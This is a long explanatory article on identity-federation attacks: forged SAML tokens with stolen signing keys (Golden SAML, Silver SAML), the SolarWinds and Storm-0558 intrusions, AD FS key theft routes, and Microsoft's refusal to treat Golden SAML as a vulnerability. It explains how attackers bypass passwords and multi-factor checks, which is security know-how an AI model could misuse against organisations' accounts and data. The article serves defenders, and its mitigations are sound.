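# Forged tokens and abused identity federation: Golden SAML, Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard

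## How an identity provider vouches for a user

Identity federation lets an organisation's computer systems accept sign-ins that another system has already checked. An employee signs in once, to a system the company chose, and can then open mail, file storage and payroll at several outside firms without having a password at any of them. The system that checks the employee is the identity provider, and each service the employee then opens is a relying party. The identity provider issues a token, a signed statement about the user that the relying party accepts as proof.

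Anyone who can present an acceptable token therefore gets in, whether or not a real user has signed in. Three intrusions made this widely known. The SolarWinds campaign came to light in December 2020. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read government mail in the company's cloud. In 2024, Microsoft disclosed a break-in at the company by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers got their access differently each time, and the differences are easiest to see by comparison with a normal sign-in.

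### One sign-in from start to finish

An engineer at an AI developer wants a file from a storage bucket, a named container for files that the developer rents from a cloud company. The bucket holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. The engineer opens the bucket's page in a browser. The browser has no session with the storage service yet, so the service redirects it to the developer's identity provider.

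The identity provider's policy for the storage service requires multi-factor authentication, meaning two or more different kinds of evidence. The engineer types a password and approves a prompt on a registered phone. The identity provider writes and signs a token, then sends it back through the browser to the storage service. The storage service checks the token, looks up whether the engineer may read this bucket, and shows the files. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) breaks a typical sign-in into similar steps. It is draft guidance for federal agencies and cloud companies from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

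Administrators have to set this up beforehand. They add the developer's identity provider to the storage service's list of providers whose tokens it accepts, along with the key for checking the provider's signatures or a web address where the service can fetch that key. In Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity provider for organisations, every tenant publishes a document with its issuer name and sign-in addresses for this purpose. A tenant is one customer's separate area, here the AI developer's, with its own users and rules inside a shared cloud service.

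Many relying parties list only one identity provider, according to *General-Purpose IdPs*, a chapter in the federation volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025). The chapter bans wildcard entries, which match any name that fits a pattern, because they could admit an impostor.

### What the token contains

A token is a piece of text. Entra ID's access tokens use a format called the JSON Web Token, which has a header, a body and a signature, separated by full stops. The body holds claims, each of which is an item of information about the user, the sign-in or the token itself, stored as a name and a value. In the engineer's token, the issuer claim identifies the developer's identity provider, and the subject claim identifies the engineer. The audience claim identifies the storage service, the only party that should accept this token. The expiry claim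 gives the time after which nobody should accept it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require eight items in all, including the time of issue, a unique identifier for the token and the time at which the user last authenticated.

Anyone with a copy of the body can read it, because the encoding hides nothing. Only the signature protects the body, by guarding against changes. It is a public-key signature, so the identity provider keeps a private key, called its signing key, and publishes a related public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the private key.

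With RS256, an algorithm that Entra ID uses, the public key is a pair of numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third number, *d*. To sign a token, the identity provider first runs the header and body through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length number that changes if even one character does. It pads this hash to make a larger number, *m*, then computes the signature, *s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*, which is the remainder after dividing *m*^*d* by *n*. The storage service computes *m* from the token it received and checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *m*. If someone has altered the expiry time or swapped in another user's name, the two numbers won't match. Nobody has publicly shown a way to compute *d* from *n* and *e* at the key sizes that identity providers now use, so in practice a forger needs either the signing key or a relying party that doesn't check tokens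 properly.

This arithmetic does not check who presents the token. The engineer's token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, without proof that they are its rightful owner. According to NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, an attacker who can capture or manufacture a valid token can impersonate the user at the relying party.

The storage service also does not contact the identity provider to check that it issued this token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call such a design stateless. The token contains all the information needed for the decision, which suits services that handle very large numbers of requests and services that belong to different organisations. The alternative is a central server that keeps a live record of every session, where an administrator can cancel a session at once. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the central server as generally more secure but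 usually unworkable for federation.

In multi-factor authentication, the storage service, as the relying party, never handles the password or the phone. NIST leaves the checking of such evidence to the identity provider, and the relying party receives the result, if at all, as another claim in the token. The eight items that Galluzzo and Regenscheid require include when the user authenticated but not how. In the older of Entra ID's two token versions, the claim is a list of methods called "amr", and Microsoft uses the value "mfa" in that list to mark a sign-in with multiple factors. *Abusing AD FS Replication* (Bienstock, 2021) describes the same reliance on the identity provider in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft software that customers run on their own servers as an identity provider. To Microsoft 365, the company's cloud office suite, "it doesn't matter how AD FS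 performed the verification". An attacker who can sign tokens can therefore write the claim without having to defeat a second factor.

At NIST's strictest federation level, the user must also prove possession of a hardware key or certificate directly to the relying party, so a token alone is not enough. Galluzzo and Regenscheid do not expect most organisations to adopt this level, even for sensitive systems, because it is inconvenient for users.

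### Programs that hold tokens

Suppose the developer also runs a program that copies new files from the bucket to a backup every night. Because no engineer is there to approve a prompt, someone registers the program with the identity provider as an OAuth application, which is a program that receives tokens in its own name or on a user's behalf. The program identifies itself with its own secret or certificate.

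After registration, the application still needs a grant to access the bucket. A grant is a recorded permission that lets an application or user reach a resource. When a user or administrator gives a grant to an application, this is called consent. The permissions then appear in the application's tokens. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID, the "scp" claim lists what the application may do on behalf of a signed-in user, and the "roles" claim lists what it may do in its own name, with no user present. The engineer also needs a grant, typically through membership in a group that has read access to the bucket.

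Three standards govern most of these exchanges. SAML, the oldest, sends a signed XML document called an assertion through the browser to a web application, and is poorly suited to mobile apps and to programs that call other programs. OAuth gives a program an access token that determines what it may do in a particular service. OpenID Connect adds to OAuth an ID token that identifies the user, and Microsoft warns developers not to use that token to decide what the user may access. In SAML, a relying party is called a "service provider", but the logic of signing and checking is the same in all three standards.

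### The acceptance rule

A correct relying party lets a request through only if all of these hold:

1. The signature verifies under a public key that the relying party trusts for this issuer and this audience.
2. The present time falls within the token's validity period.
3. The audience claim matches this relying party.
4. The tenant claim matches the tenant that owns the data.
5. A grant allows this user or application to do what the request asks.

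The list combines NIST's requirements with Microsoft's instructions for developers who build services that rely on Entra ID. Microsoft notes that those instructions do not cover its own services, which may check tokens by different rules.

The storage service must accept each public key only for tokens from the issuer that may use it. NIST's *C.3 Guidance for Relying Parties*, written for an earlier edition of the guidelines, states, "Validating the signature is not enough." The storage service has many customers and so holds many public keys, including, say, one from a hospital's identity provider. If the service tried each key until one fitted, the hospital's identity provider could sign a token about the AI developer's engineer and the signature would verify. For services that accept tokens from many tenants, Microsoft publishes a list of public keys with the permitted issuer beside each,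 and tells developers to restrict the keys accordingly. A signing key's scope is the accounts, services and period for which its tokens are acceptable.

Time limits matter mostly because bearer tokens leak. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum lifetime of one hour, though they concede that a single limit is hard to set. By default, Entra ID gives each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, which spreads out renewal requests. A longer-lived refresh token lets the engineer's software get the next access token without another sign-in. A SAML assertion can expire much sooner because it is used only to open a session. NIST considers a few minutes ample and also wants the relying party to accept each assertion only once. Single use would not work for an access token, which a program presents with every request for an hour.

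The audience test stops a token issued for one service from being used at another. For example, the developer's staff might order lunch on an outside website that uses the same identity provider. When the engineer signs in there, the site receives a genuine token that has a valid signature, expires in an hour and names the engineer. If the storage service ignored the audience claim, whoever runs the lunch site could present that token and read the bucket.

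A subject identifier only has meaning inside its own tenant, so a service that ignores the tenant can confuse two different people who are both user "ABC123". Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims* tells developers never to let a request from one tenant reach another's data. It also warns that checking only the tenant and the presence of some user or application identifier in the token may let in every program registered in the tenant along with the people. It rules out basing access on email addresses, since they are not unique and a tenant's administrators can sometimes change them.

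A relying party that omits one of these tests produces no error messages or failed logins in normal use, because legitimate users have valid tokens that would pass the test anyway. NIST therefore advises operators to send the service invalid tokens (unsigned, expired, or with the wrong audience) and confirm that it rejects them.

### Five ways to get in wrongly

The rule separates three kinds of abuse. A stolen token is one that the identity provider properly issued and someone else then copied and reused. A forged token is one that the identity provider never issued but a relying party accepts. In the third kind, an attacker gets the identity provider to issue a genuine token. Press coverage often confuses stolen and forged tokens.

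| Way in | In the engineer's case | Why the storage service allows the request |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | Malware on the engineer's laptop copies the token, and an intruder presents it from another machine. | The token is genuine, and a bearer token works for any holder until it expires. |
| Token forged with a stolen key | An intruder copies the identity provider's signing key and writes a token in the engineer's name. | The signature verifies, and the intruder has filled in every claim to suit. |
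| Token accepted because a test is missing or wrong | The operator of the lunch site presents the engineer's token, and the storage service does not compare audiences. | The test that would have stopped the token does not run, or runs incorrectly. |
| Valid token issued on a bad grant | An intruder takes over an administrator's account and gives an application permission to read the bucket. | Every test passes, against a grant that should not exist. |
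| New issuer added to the trusted list | An intruder with administrator rights over the storage tenant lists an identity provider of their own. | The intruder's key now counts as a trusted one. |

The three cases fall under different rows. In the SolarWinds campaign, the attackers forged SAML assertions with stolen federation keys, a technique that Reiner (2017) had described and named three years earlier in *Golden SAML*. Storm-0558 also had a stolen signing key, but the case belongs under the missing or wrong test because the key was meant for a different class of accounts, and a correct check would have refused its tokens at the mailboxes the group was after. Midnight Blizzard's abuse of OAuth applications inside Microsoft belongs under the bad grant, since the identity provider issued the tokens in the ordinary way. Each case is placed by its decisive step, though a long intrusion can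 fall under several rows at once.

The stolen key and the added issuer are also easy to confuse, since the intruder signs tokens in both cases. Using a stolen key leaves the storage service's settings unchanged. An intruder who adds an issuer steals no key and, strictly speaking, forges nothing, because the new identity provider really did issue the token. However, that provider appears in the trusted list, where an administrator who looks can find it.

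Galluzzo and Regenscheid list four threats: forging or modifying a token, using it in the wrong place, replaying it, and compromising the signing key. Together these cover the first three rows of the table. The list omits the bad grant and the added issuer, which is understandable because the guidance is about protecting keys and tokens, and an intruder who can write to the list of grants or issuers doesn't need to steal a key or token.

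## Forging assertions with a stolen federation key: Golden SAML and SolarWinds

In a Golden SAML attack, an attacker forges SAML assertions with a signing key stolen from an organisation's identity provider. The attacker writes an assertion about a chosen user, signs it and sends it to a relying party, which opens a session because the signature is valid. The identity provider is not involved and could be offline at the time.

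Official sources define the technique differently. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a public list of attack methods, covers any assertion that an attacker makes from scratch rather than steals from a legitimate user. This includes attacks where the attacker sets up a new identity provider and gets the victim's services to trust it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a narrower definition. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes adding a new trusted server as an alternative to stealing the key "as part of a standard Golden SAML attack". The narrower definition is more useful because a victim has to replace a stolen key but remove an added issuer from the trusted list.

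### The golden ticket

Golden SAML takes its name from an older attack on Kerberos, the protocol that Windows networks use for sign-in. When an employee logs on, a server called a domain controller checks the password and issues a ticket-granting ticket. The employee's computer later exchanges this for tickets to particular file servers and printers. The domain controller protects the ticket-granting ticket with the secret key of one special account. Anyone who copies that key can forge a ticket-granting ticket for any user in the network. Benjamin Delpy, who introduced the attack, called the forged ticket a golden ticket.

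Roger Grimes argued in 2014 that a golden ticket attack forges the ticket-issuing service itself, because the attacker can then do everything the service does. Reiner, of the security company CyberArk, applied the same reasoning to federation and described Golden SAML as forging an identity provider.

| | Golden ticket | Golden SAML |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The key of the account that protects Kerberos tickets | The identity provider's token-signing key |
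| Forged object | A ticket-granting ticket | A SAML assertion |
| Who accepts it | The organisation's own Windows network | Every relying party that trusts the identity provider, including other companies' cloud services |
| Access needed to steal the key | Domain administrator | The account that runs the identity provider's software, in the case of AD FS |

The last row matters because, as Reiner pointed out, stealing the AD FS key requires less access than stealing a golden ticket key. Stealing a golden ticket key takes domain administrator access, which already gives an attacker control of the whole Windows network. The AD FS key can be stolen through the account that runs AD FS, an ordinary service account that administrators may not guard as closely. That key also opens services that a domain administrator's password would not necessarily open.

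### Why the usual defences do not help

Most organisations reset passwords after a break-in. This locks out an intruder who has been signing in as an employee, but it does not stop Golden SAML. The identity provider checks the user's password before issuing an assertion, and an attacker who forges the assertion skips that check. The assertion itself contains no password or anything derived from one. Reiner listed this resistance to password resets among the technique's advantages for an attacker.

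Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a forged assertion either, because the forger also writes the claim that the user passed it. It may well stop attackers earlier, when they are still trying to get into the network where the key is. A relying party would stop the forged assertion if it required its own proof from the user, as it must at NIST's strictest federation level.

Keeping an intruder off the network does not prevent forgery once the key has been stolen. The attacker can compute an assertion on any computer, without being on the victim's network or in its federation, and cloud services accept sign-ins from the public internet. An organisation can find the malware, rebuild the infected servers and close the hole the attackers came through, and the attackers can still read its mail.

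The attacker loses access once the organisation replaces the signing key and relying parties stop accepting the old one. Until then, a forged assertion may expire after an hour, but the attacker can use the key to make more. Reiner observed that the key does not renew itself, and recommended that organisations replace it automatically on a schedule.

### What the forger can and cannot choose

The forger controls everything inside the assertion and nothing that the relying party knows from elsewhere.

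According to Reiner, the attacker can set the user name, permissions and validity period in the assertion at will. In some applications the user need not even exist, presumably because the application keeps no user list of its own and accepts anyone the identity provider vouches for. A SAML token normally lasts one hour, according to MITRE, but a forger can make it last a day or a year.

A forged assertion must still name the issuer and audience that the relying party expects, so it works only at services that already trust this identity provider. If a service keeps its own record of each user's rights, the forger can choose which user to impersonate but not what that user may do. This limit gives little protection in practice, since the obvious choice is an administrator. Microsoft (2020) wrote that forged tokens let the SolarWinds attackers impersonate any existing account in the organisation,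 "including highly privileged accounts".

Finally, the relying party may apply tests of its own to the assertion, and Reiner ran into one of these.

### CyberArk's demonstration against AWS

Reiner's demonstration in November 2017 used Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. It assumed that an attacker had already broken into a company's Windows network, that the company used AD FS as its identity provider, and that its AWS account trusted AD FS. The attacker therefore had the signing key, the identity provider's name and the name of a role in the AWS account. (A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a user can take on for a while.)

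The demonstration started on a computer with no valid AWS credentials. A program that CyberArk wrote and released with the article built an assertion naming a user and the desired role, signed it with the stolen key, and sent it to the AWS service that exchanges assertions for temporary credentials. AWS returned an access key and a session token, which let the computer act in the company's cloud account with the role's permissions. The program sent no password and made no request to AD FS.

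Reiner could give the forged response any validity period, but Amazon's servers separately checked when the response had been generated and refused it if that was more than five minutes earlier, even if it had not expired.

The five-minute test barely hinders a forger who has the key, because they can sign a new response whenever they need one. It only prevents them from stockpiling responses. The test is more useful against a thief who has copied a single response but doesn't have the key. The temporary credentials also expire, but the forger can sign another response to get new ones.

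Reiner showed the attack with one identity provider and one cloud, and argued that it would work against any service that accepts SAML 2.0. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, supports this with a case that did not involve AD FS. Attackers had used a previously unknown flaw to compromise two VMware identity products, then forged assertions to reach the victim's data. The NSA also said, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, that the technique had been in use since at least 2017. So attackers were probably forging assertions at about the time CyberArk published, if not before.

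### From a poisoned update to cloud mail

SolarWinds is an American company that sells software for managing networks. Organisations install one of its products, Orion, on their own servers to monitor the rest of their equipment. Attackers broke into SolarWinds in autumn 2019. In October they added harmless code to an Orion release to test whether it would reach customers, as Kevin Mandia, the chief executive of the security company FireEye, testified in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). The code did reach customers, and updates released between March and June 2020 then carried a backdoor, or hidden entrance.

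The attackers had altered the build process, which turns source code into the finished program, so anyone reading the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds also signed the finished updates with its own certificate, so customers' computers treated them as genuine. This software signature is unrelated to the key that signs SAML assertions. In February 2021 the company still did not know how the attackers had first got in, but had narrowed the possibilities to three.

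The backdoor in the update contacted a server controlled by the attackers, who then picked the organisations they wanted and left the rest alone, so installing the update did not by itself mean that anything was stolen. Orion was useful to the attackers because it needs wide access to a network to monitor all of it. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* noted that administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges".

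At the chosen victims, the attackers went from ordinary user rights to administrator rights on the organisation's own network. According to Microsoft, they then used those rights to take over the organisation's most powerful cloud administrator account, obtain the SAML signing certificate, or both. CISA observed the second route at AD FS, where the attackers located the signing capability and went on to forge tokens. The cloud services accepted these tokens without checking back with the identity provider, so the attackers could get from the organisation's own servers into its cloud without breaking into the cloud itself.

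The attackers used the forged tokens mainly to read hosted mail and data in other services, which they collected through the same programming interfaces that legitimate software uses. In several cases they targeted the mailboxes of IT staff and of the people responding to the intrusion, so CISA told victims to discuss their findings and plans outside the compromised network, which the attackers might be watching. The attackers also added their own credentials to existing applications, and in some cases added new trusted issuers, so that they would not depend on forged assertions.

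FireEye was one of the victims. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the attackers went first for the company's keys and tokens, got past its two-factor authentication, and moved to its Microsoft 365 mail and documents. They also took the tools FireEye uses to test its clients' defences. The company discovered the intrusion itself and contacted Microsoft in late November 2020, and the campaign became public in December. On 13 December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, to which it also attributes Midnight Blizzard.

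### How many victims suffered forged assertions

News reports gave very different numbers of victims, mostly because they counted different things. The official figures come from early 2021, and each covers a different stage of the campaign.

| Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 17,000 (often rounded to 18,000) | Smith and other witnesses | Customers who received the poisoned Orion update |
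| About 100 companies and 9 federal agencies | Anne Neuberger of the White House, 17 February 2021 | US organisations that the government considered victims |
| 60 | Smith | Microsoft customers whom Microsoft told that the attackers had compromised them |
| 15 percent of those that Microsoft identified | Smith | Victims against whom the attackers used forged SAML tokens |

The last two rows come from Smith (2021), *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, the written testimony that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the Senate on 23 February 2021. If the percentage is of the 60 customers, as the testimony implies, the attackers used forged assertions against about nine organisations, or 15 percent. (The number of federal agencies is also nine, but this is a coincidence, and nothing in the testimony connects the two groups.) In the other 85 percent, the attackers got credentials for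 Microsoft's cloud in some other way. Smith added at the hearing that in all of the 15 percent, the attackers already had elevated privileges inside the network before they forged anything.

Most of the known cloud victims of the SolarWinds campaign were not victims of Golden SAML. Bienstock, of the incident-response firm Mandiant, called the theft of the AD FS key one of the group's key techniques, and George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Senate that it was among the most sophisticated aspects of the campaign. Both descriptions concern what the attackers were able to do, so they can be true even though the attackers used the technique against only nine organisations, or 15 percent of the known cloud victims.

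Conversely, some victims of forged assertions may not have been victims of the poisoned update. CISA investigated incidents in which it saw the abuse of SAML tokens typical of this group but found no compromised copy of Orion. In some networks the attackers had got in by guessing passwords, trying a few common passwords against many accounts, or using administrators' credentials that the organisation had not properly protected. Smith believed that they had used up to a dozen ways of getting in over the preceding year. Any of these ways into a network could be combined with any way of moving from there into the cloud.

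The attackers also bypassed multi-factor authentication in other ways. CISA relayed a report from the security firm Volexity that the same group had stolen a secret from an organisation's installation of Duo, a product that adds a second factor, and used it to produce a browser cookie that satisfied the check on web mail. Like Golden SAML, this attack used a stolen secret to forge proof of a successful check, but it involved no assertion or federation key.

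How far to trust the 15 percent depends on what Microsoft could see. Its only view was of traffic between the victims' networks and Microsoft's own cloud. Smith was open about this, and warned that studying only the victims identified so far would introduce a selection bias. There are reasons to expect an error in either direction:

- A forged assertion looks like an ordinary sign-in at the relying party, so investigators may have missed some of them and counted the victims under another heading or not at all.
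- A stolen AD FS key also works at other companies' services, as the AWS demonstration showed, and Microsoft would not have seen assertions presented there.
- Smith knew of victims where the attackers had stayed entirely on the organisation's own servers. None of these appears among the 60, and adding them would lower the share that suffered forged assertions against a cloud.

Microsoft also had an interest in a low figure, because AD FS is its product. NDTV reported Senator Ron Wyden's complaint that the company had failed to fix a known problem. However, no one else has published a count that replaces Microsoft's. The best reading of the record is that investigators knew of about nine cases by February 2021 and that the true number was probably higher by an unknown amount.

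When MITRE last revised its entry, in October 2025, SolarWinds was the only campaign it listed as an example of attackers forging SAML tokens. That may be because groups rarely forge these tokens or because they are rarely caught.

### AD FS keys in 2026

AD FS encrypts its signing key, and the organisation's directory holds the secret needed to decrypt it. For years, defenders had concentrated on the AD FS server and the account that runs it. In April 2021, Bienstock showed that an intruder with the right privileges could obtain the encrypted key from elsewhere on the internal network without logging on to the server, because AD FS servers in a group copy their settings to one another. At the time, Mandiant had not seen attackers do this. Bienstock recommended that AD FS servers accept the connections used for this copying only from one another.

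Mandiant's *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes a red-team exercise, an attack that a client commissions on its own systems. The team first obtained the signing key by the established method and forged an assertion with it, but Entra ID rejected the assertion because the key was out of date. The client had turned off AD FS's automatic certificate renewal and was replacing certificates by hand. At the last replacement, somebody had put the new certificate into use without updating the AD FS configuration, so the team had recovered the record of a certificate that AD FS no longer signed with.

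This had protected the client by accident, and only briefly. The live key was still on the server, where anyone with full control of the machine could get it. The team recovered the key and forged an assertion in the name of a Global Administrator, the highest role in Entra ID. Entra ID accepted the assertion and gave the team that role's access.

The exercise shows that the attack still works against a current Microsoft cloud, though it says nothing about how often criminals or spies use it. Mathew was careful to limit some of the findings to the one environment that the team had assessed, but described the underlying configuration, with automatic renewal off and manual replacement, as common in large organisations. Mathew advises organisations to:

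- protect AD FS servers as strictly as domain controllers, and assume that the key is gone if an intruder gains full control of one;
- update the AD FS configuration after each manual replacement, and check that it agrees with the certificate actually in use;
- review every relying party that trusts the server, and not only Microsoft's, because a stolen key works at all of them;
- keep the signing key in dedicated hardware, or move away from AD FS altogether.

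On 14 July 2026, a week after Mathew's report, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in AD FS itself (CVE-2026-56155). Microsoft's *Active Directory Federation Services Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that attackers were already exploiting it. An attacker with an ordinary account can use the flaw to gain administrator privileges without any other user's help. Microsoft rated it "Important" and scored it 7.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

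Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026), a support page for administrators, describes a flaw in who can read the secret that protects the private signing keys. If the permissions on the container holding the secret are too broad, an attacker who can read it can decrypt the keys. This removes much of the usual reassurance that Golden SAML requires an attacker to control the network first. On a badly configured installation, an attacker may need little more than an ordinary account to get the federation key.

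Microsoft fixed it in two stages. The July update made AD FS check the permissions and gave administrators the option to have them corrected. Since the update of 13 October 2026, AD FS has corrected them by default, leaving access only to the top-level administrators, the operating system and the account that runs AD FS. On installations first set up on Windows Server 2012 or 2012 R2, the correction can fail until an administrator grants AD FS the rights to make it. If somebody has already copied the key, tighter permissions don't help, and the key has to be replaced.

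The US government moved faster than Microsoft's timetable. According to *Actively Exploited Privilege Escalation in Microsoft Active Directory Federation Services*, a brief by the security consultancy 1898 & Co., CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. Microsoft's incident-response team was credited with finding the flaw, which suggests that it came to light during the investigation of a real break-in. Microsoft does not identify the attackers in either of its documents or say whether they went on to forge assertions, so it would be premature to call this a second SolarWinds.

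### Silver SAML

Mathew's last piece of advice, to move away from AD FS, matches Smith's first recommendation to the Senate in 2021, which was to put the authentication service in the cloud. An organisation that does so usually makes Entra ID its identity provider, and then has no AD FS server from which attackers can steal a key. In 2024, researchers at the identity-security company Semperis pointed out that a version of the attack, which they named Silver SAML, still works after the move.

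Entra ID signs SAML assertions when a company uses it to let employees into outside applications, such as a payroll or sales system. If Entra ID generates the signing certificate, nobody can export the private key. Administrators can instead upload a certificate made elsewhere, which some organisations prefer because they manage all their certificates in one place or have a policy on who may issue them. Copies of the private key may then remain in the system that made it, or in the files and messages staff used to pass it on. Anyone who finds a copy can forge assertions for the applications that accept that certificate, without access to Entra ID.

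A stolen Entra ID signing key gives access to less than a stolen AD FS key. Entra ID assigns signing certificates per application, so one key gives access to one application unless the organisation has used the same certificate for several. It does not give access to Microsoft 365, because Entra ID is the identity provider for these sign-ins and the outside application is the relying party. The damage depends on what the application holds, and could be great for a payroll system or a source code repository. Semperis's main advice is to let Entra ID generate its own SAML signing certificates, so that no copy of the private key exists outside it.

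## Whether Golden SAML counts as a vulnerability

CyberArk publicly described Golden SAML three years before the SolarWinds campaign came to light, and Microsoft issued no update to prevent it in that time. The company held that there was no vulnerability to patch. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, says he raised the problem before CyberArk did and that managers turned him away partly for commercial reasons.

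Microsoft uses the "vulnerability" label to help decide whether a reported problem gets a security update. Whether the company should have warned customers about Golden SAML is a separate question, since a company can warn people about a danger it cannot patch.

### What a security boundary is

Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* is an informal guide to how the Microsoft Security Response Center sorts reports of weaknesses in the company's products. According to the guide, staff ask whether the weakness could let an attacker compromise the product's integrity, availability or confidentiality, and whether it breaks the product's "security boundary".

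A security boundary is a line in or around a system that an attacker should not be able to cross without permission. The usual example is the one between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft intends to fix flaws that let an ordinary program break into the kernel, but it does not consider it a flaw when an administrator gets in, because an administrator already controls the machine.

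The guide uses the term without defining it. Former employees told the American investigative newsroom ProPublica in 2024 that it had no formal definition when Harris reported his finding, and that the center routinely used it to reject reports. By 2017, security researchers were making T-shirts that read "is not a security boundary", with a blank at the front. When Microsoft published a draft of its criteria in June 2018, experts told TechTarget that people had generally understood the policy but that nobody had properly codified it.

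Microsoft published the final version that September, defining a security boundary as a logical separation between "security domains with different levels of trust". The definition does not settle the argument about Golden SAML. The criteria cover only Windows, and the boundaries they list separate one user from another, one virtual machine from another, or a device from the network, but not an organisation's own servers from its cloud tenant.

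In another entry, Microsoft's stated goal for authentication protocols is that an attacker cannot "impersonate users gaining elevated privileges", which is a fair description of Golden SAML. But an entry that Microsoft added in January 2019 and later revised excludes attacks by anyone who already has administrator access to the machine or the Windows network. Harris told ProPublica that the center still turned him down after it had a formal definition.

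### The argument that there is nothing to fix

An attacker needs the signing key to forge an assertion, and the key is on the AD FS server. Whoever controls that server already controls the organisation, so the forgery adds no new harm. By Harris's account, the center's staff put the boundary at the organisation's own server and did not count the later move into the cloud as crossing another. In Threatpost's *SAML Post-Intrusion Attack Mirrors 'Golden Ticket'*, an article from the week of publication, Doron Naim of CyberArk similarly said that Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability because the attacker must already have compromised the network and have domain administrator access.

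Another argument is that nothing malfunctions, because AD FS signs assertions as its designers intended and the relying party checks the signature as SAML requires. Microsoft's guide excludes weaknesses that are part of a product's design and problems that come from following an imperfect but widely accepted standard. It is also unclear what a patch would do, since a forged assertion can match a genuine one in every field the relying party reads.

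CyberArk agreed that Golden SAML was not a vulnerability. Reiner wrote that the attack did not rely on a vulnerability in SAML 2.0, AWS, AD FS or any other identity provider, and compared it to the golden ticket, which vendors do not treat as a vulnerability either. Naim told Threatpost, "There isn't anyone to blame here".

In 2024 Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had been through several reviews and was "aligned with the industry consensus". The record largely supports this:

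- Lavi Lazarovitz of CyberArk told ProPublica that the firm had described the technique to a private chat group of about ten researchers before publishing. The others, including at least one from Microsoft, asked what the big deal was.
- FireEye released tools in 2019 that automated the attack. Mandia (2021), in *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc*, told Senator Ron Wyden that the company had viewed it as "a technique versus a vulnerability", and so had not reported it to the government through formal channels.
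- Wyden also asked CrowdStrike what it had done before December 2020 to urge Microsoft to fix the weakness. Kurtz (2021), in *Questions for the Record*, replied that the industry had known of the technique since at least 2017, and named no such effort.

CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft and criticised the design of AD FS after the SolarWinds campaign, so its earlier silence suggests that it shared the consensus. However, the consensus was only about what to call the problem. Reiner also wrote that the attack would be extremely difficult to detect, and urged organisations to guard the AD FS account.

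### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is that an attacker who can steal the key already controls the organisation. Naim's description of Microsoft's reasoning mentions domain administrator access, but Reiner had shown that access to the account that runs AD FS is enough to steal the key. A defender of Microsoft's position can answer that an identity provider authenticates every user, so whoever runs it is bound to be powerful. That is true, but customers needed to know it to protect the account accordingly.

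Controlling an organisation's own servers is also not the same as controlling its cloud. The two often have different administrators and different logs, and the cloud may belong to Amazon or another company. Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data, and Harris objected that, for anyone using AD FS, the cloud was only as safe as the servers on site. The best reply is that the customer chose to federate, which means letting the on-site server decide who gets in. Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a boundary remains after that choice. There was no formal definition in 2017, so the center's answer was a judgment that could have gone the other way.

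The claim that forgery adds no new harm is the weakest part of the argument. An intruder with administrator rights could reset an executive's password and sign in, but would face multi-factor authentication, and the executive would notice that the old password had stopped working. A forged assertion avoids both problems, and the intruder's activity looks like the executive's own. An intruder who controls the AD FS server might get it to issue assertions for any user without stealing the key, but would lose that ability when the organisation rebuilt the server, whereas a copied key would still work.

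Microsoft also gave administrators little help in noticing the theft of signing keys. In a 2023 letter to three US agencies, Wyden wrote that AD FS by default did not warn them when someone removed a signing key, which rarely happens for innocent reasons. Microsoft acknowledged that it had not set up its programs to detect such thefts, according to *Critics Say Microsoft Failed to Shore Up Defenses That Could Have Limited Solarwinds Hack* (2021), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal.

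### Harris's warnings

Harris worked on the team that responded to break-ins at Microsoft's most sensitive customers. In 2016 he was investigating an intrusion at a large American technology company. The attackers had reached its cloud and left little trace. He spent months testing how they might have done it and found that someone with the AD FS key could forge assertions. ProPublica does not report that he ever confirmed the attackers used this method.

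After the response center declined to act, Harris went to the managers responsible for Microsoft's sign-in products. He proposed that Microsoft tell customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, which let employees open both on-site and cloud services after signing in once. Employees would then sign in to the cloud separately, so a forged AD FS assertion would not give an attacker access to it.

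The managers, he said, agreed that the problem was huge and disagreed that they should move quickly. He recalled four objections from one of them:

- A public warning would tell attackers about the weakness.
- Federal employees had to log on with smart cards, physical cards that the government required. With the feature off, they could not have used the cards to reach cloud services.
- The change might alienate the federal government while Microsoft was seeking a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.
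- It would remove an advantage over Okta, a rival whose customers had to sign in twice.

The first two are ordinary security considerations. The smart-card problem was serious because the workaround would have removed a strong form of authentication from cloud sign-ins to prevent an attack few people had heard of. The other two are commercial, and Harris said the manager called the decision "a business decision, not a technical one".

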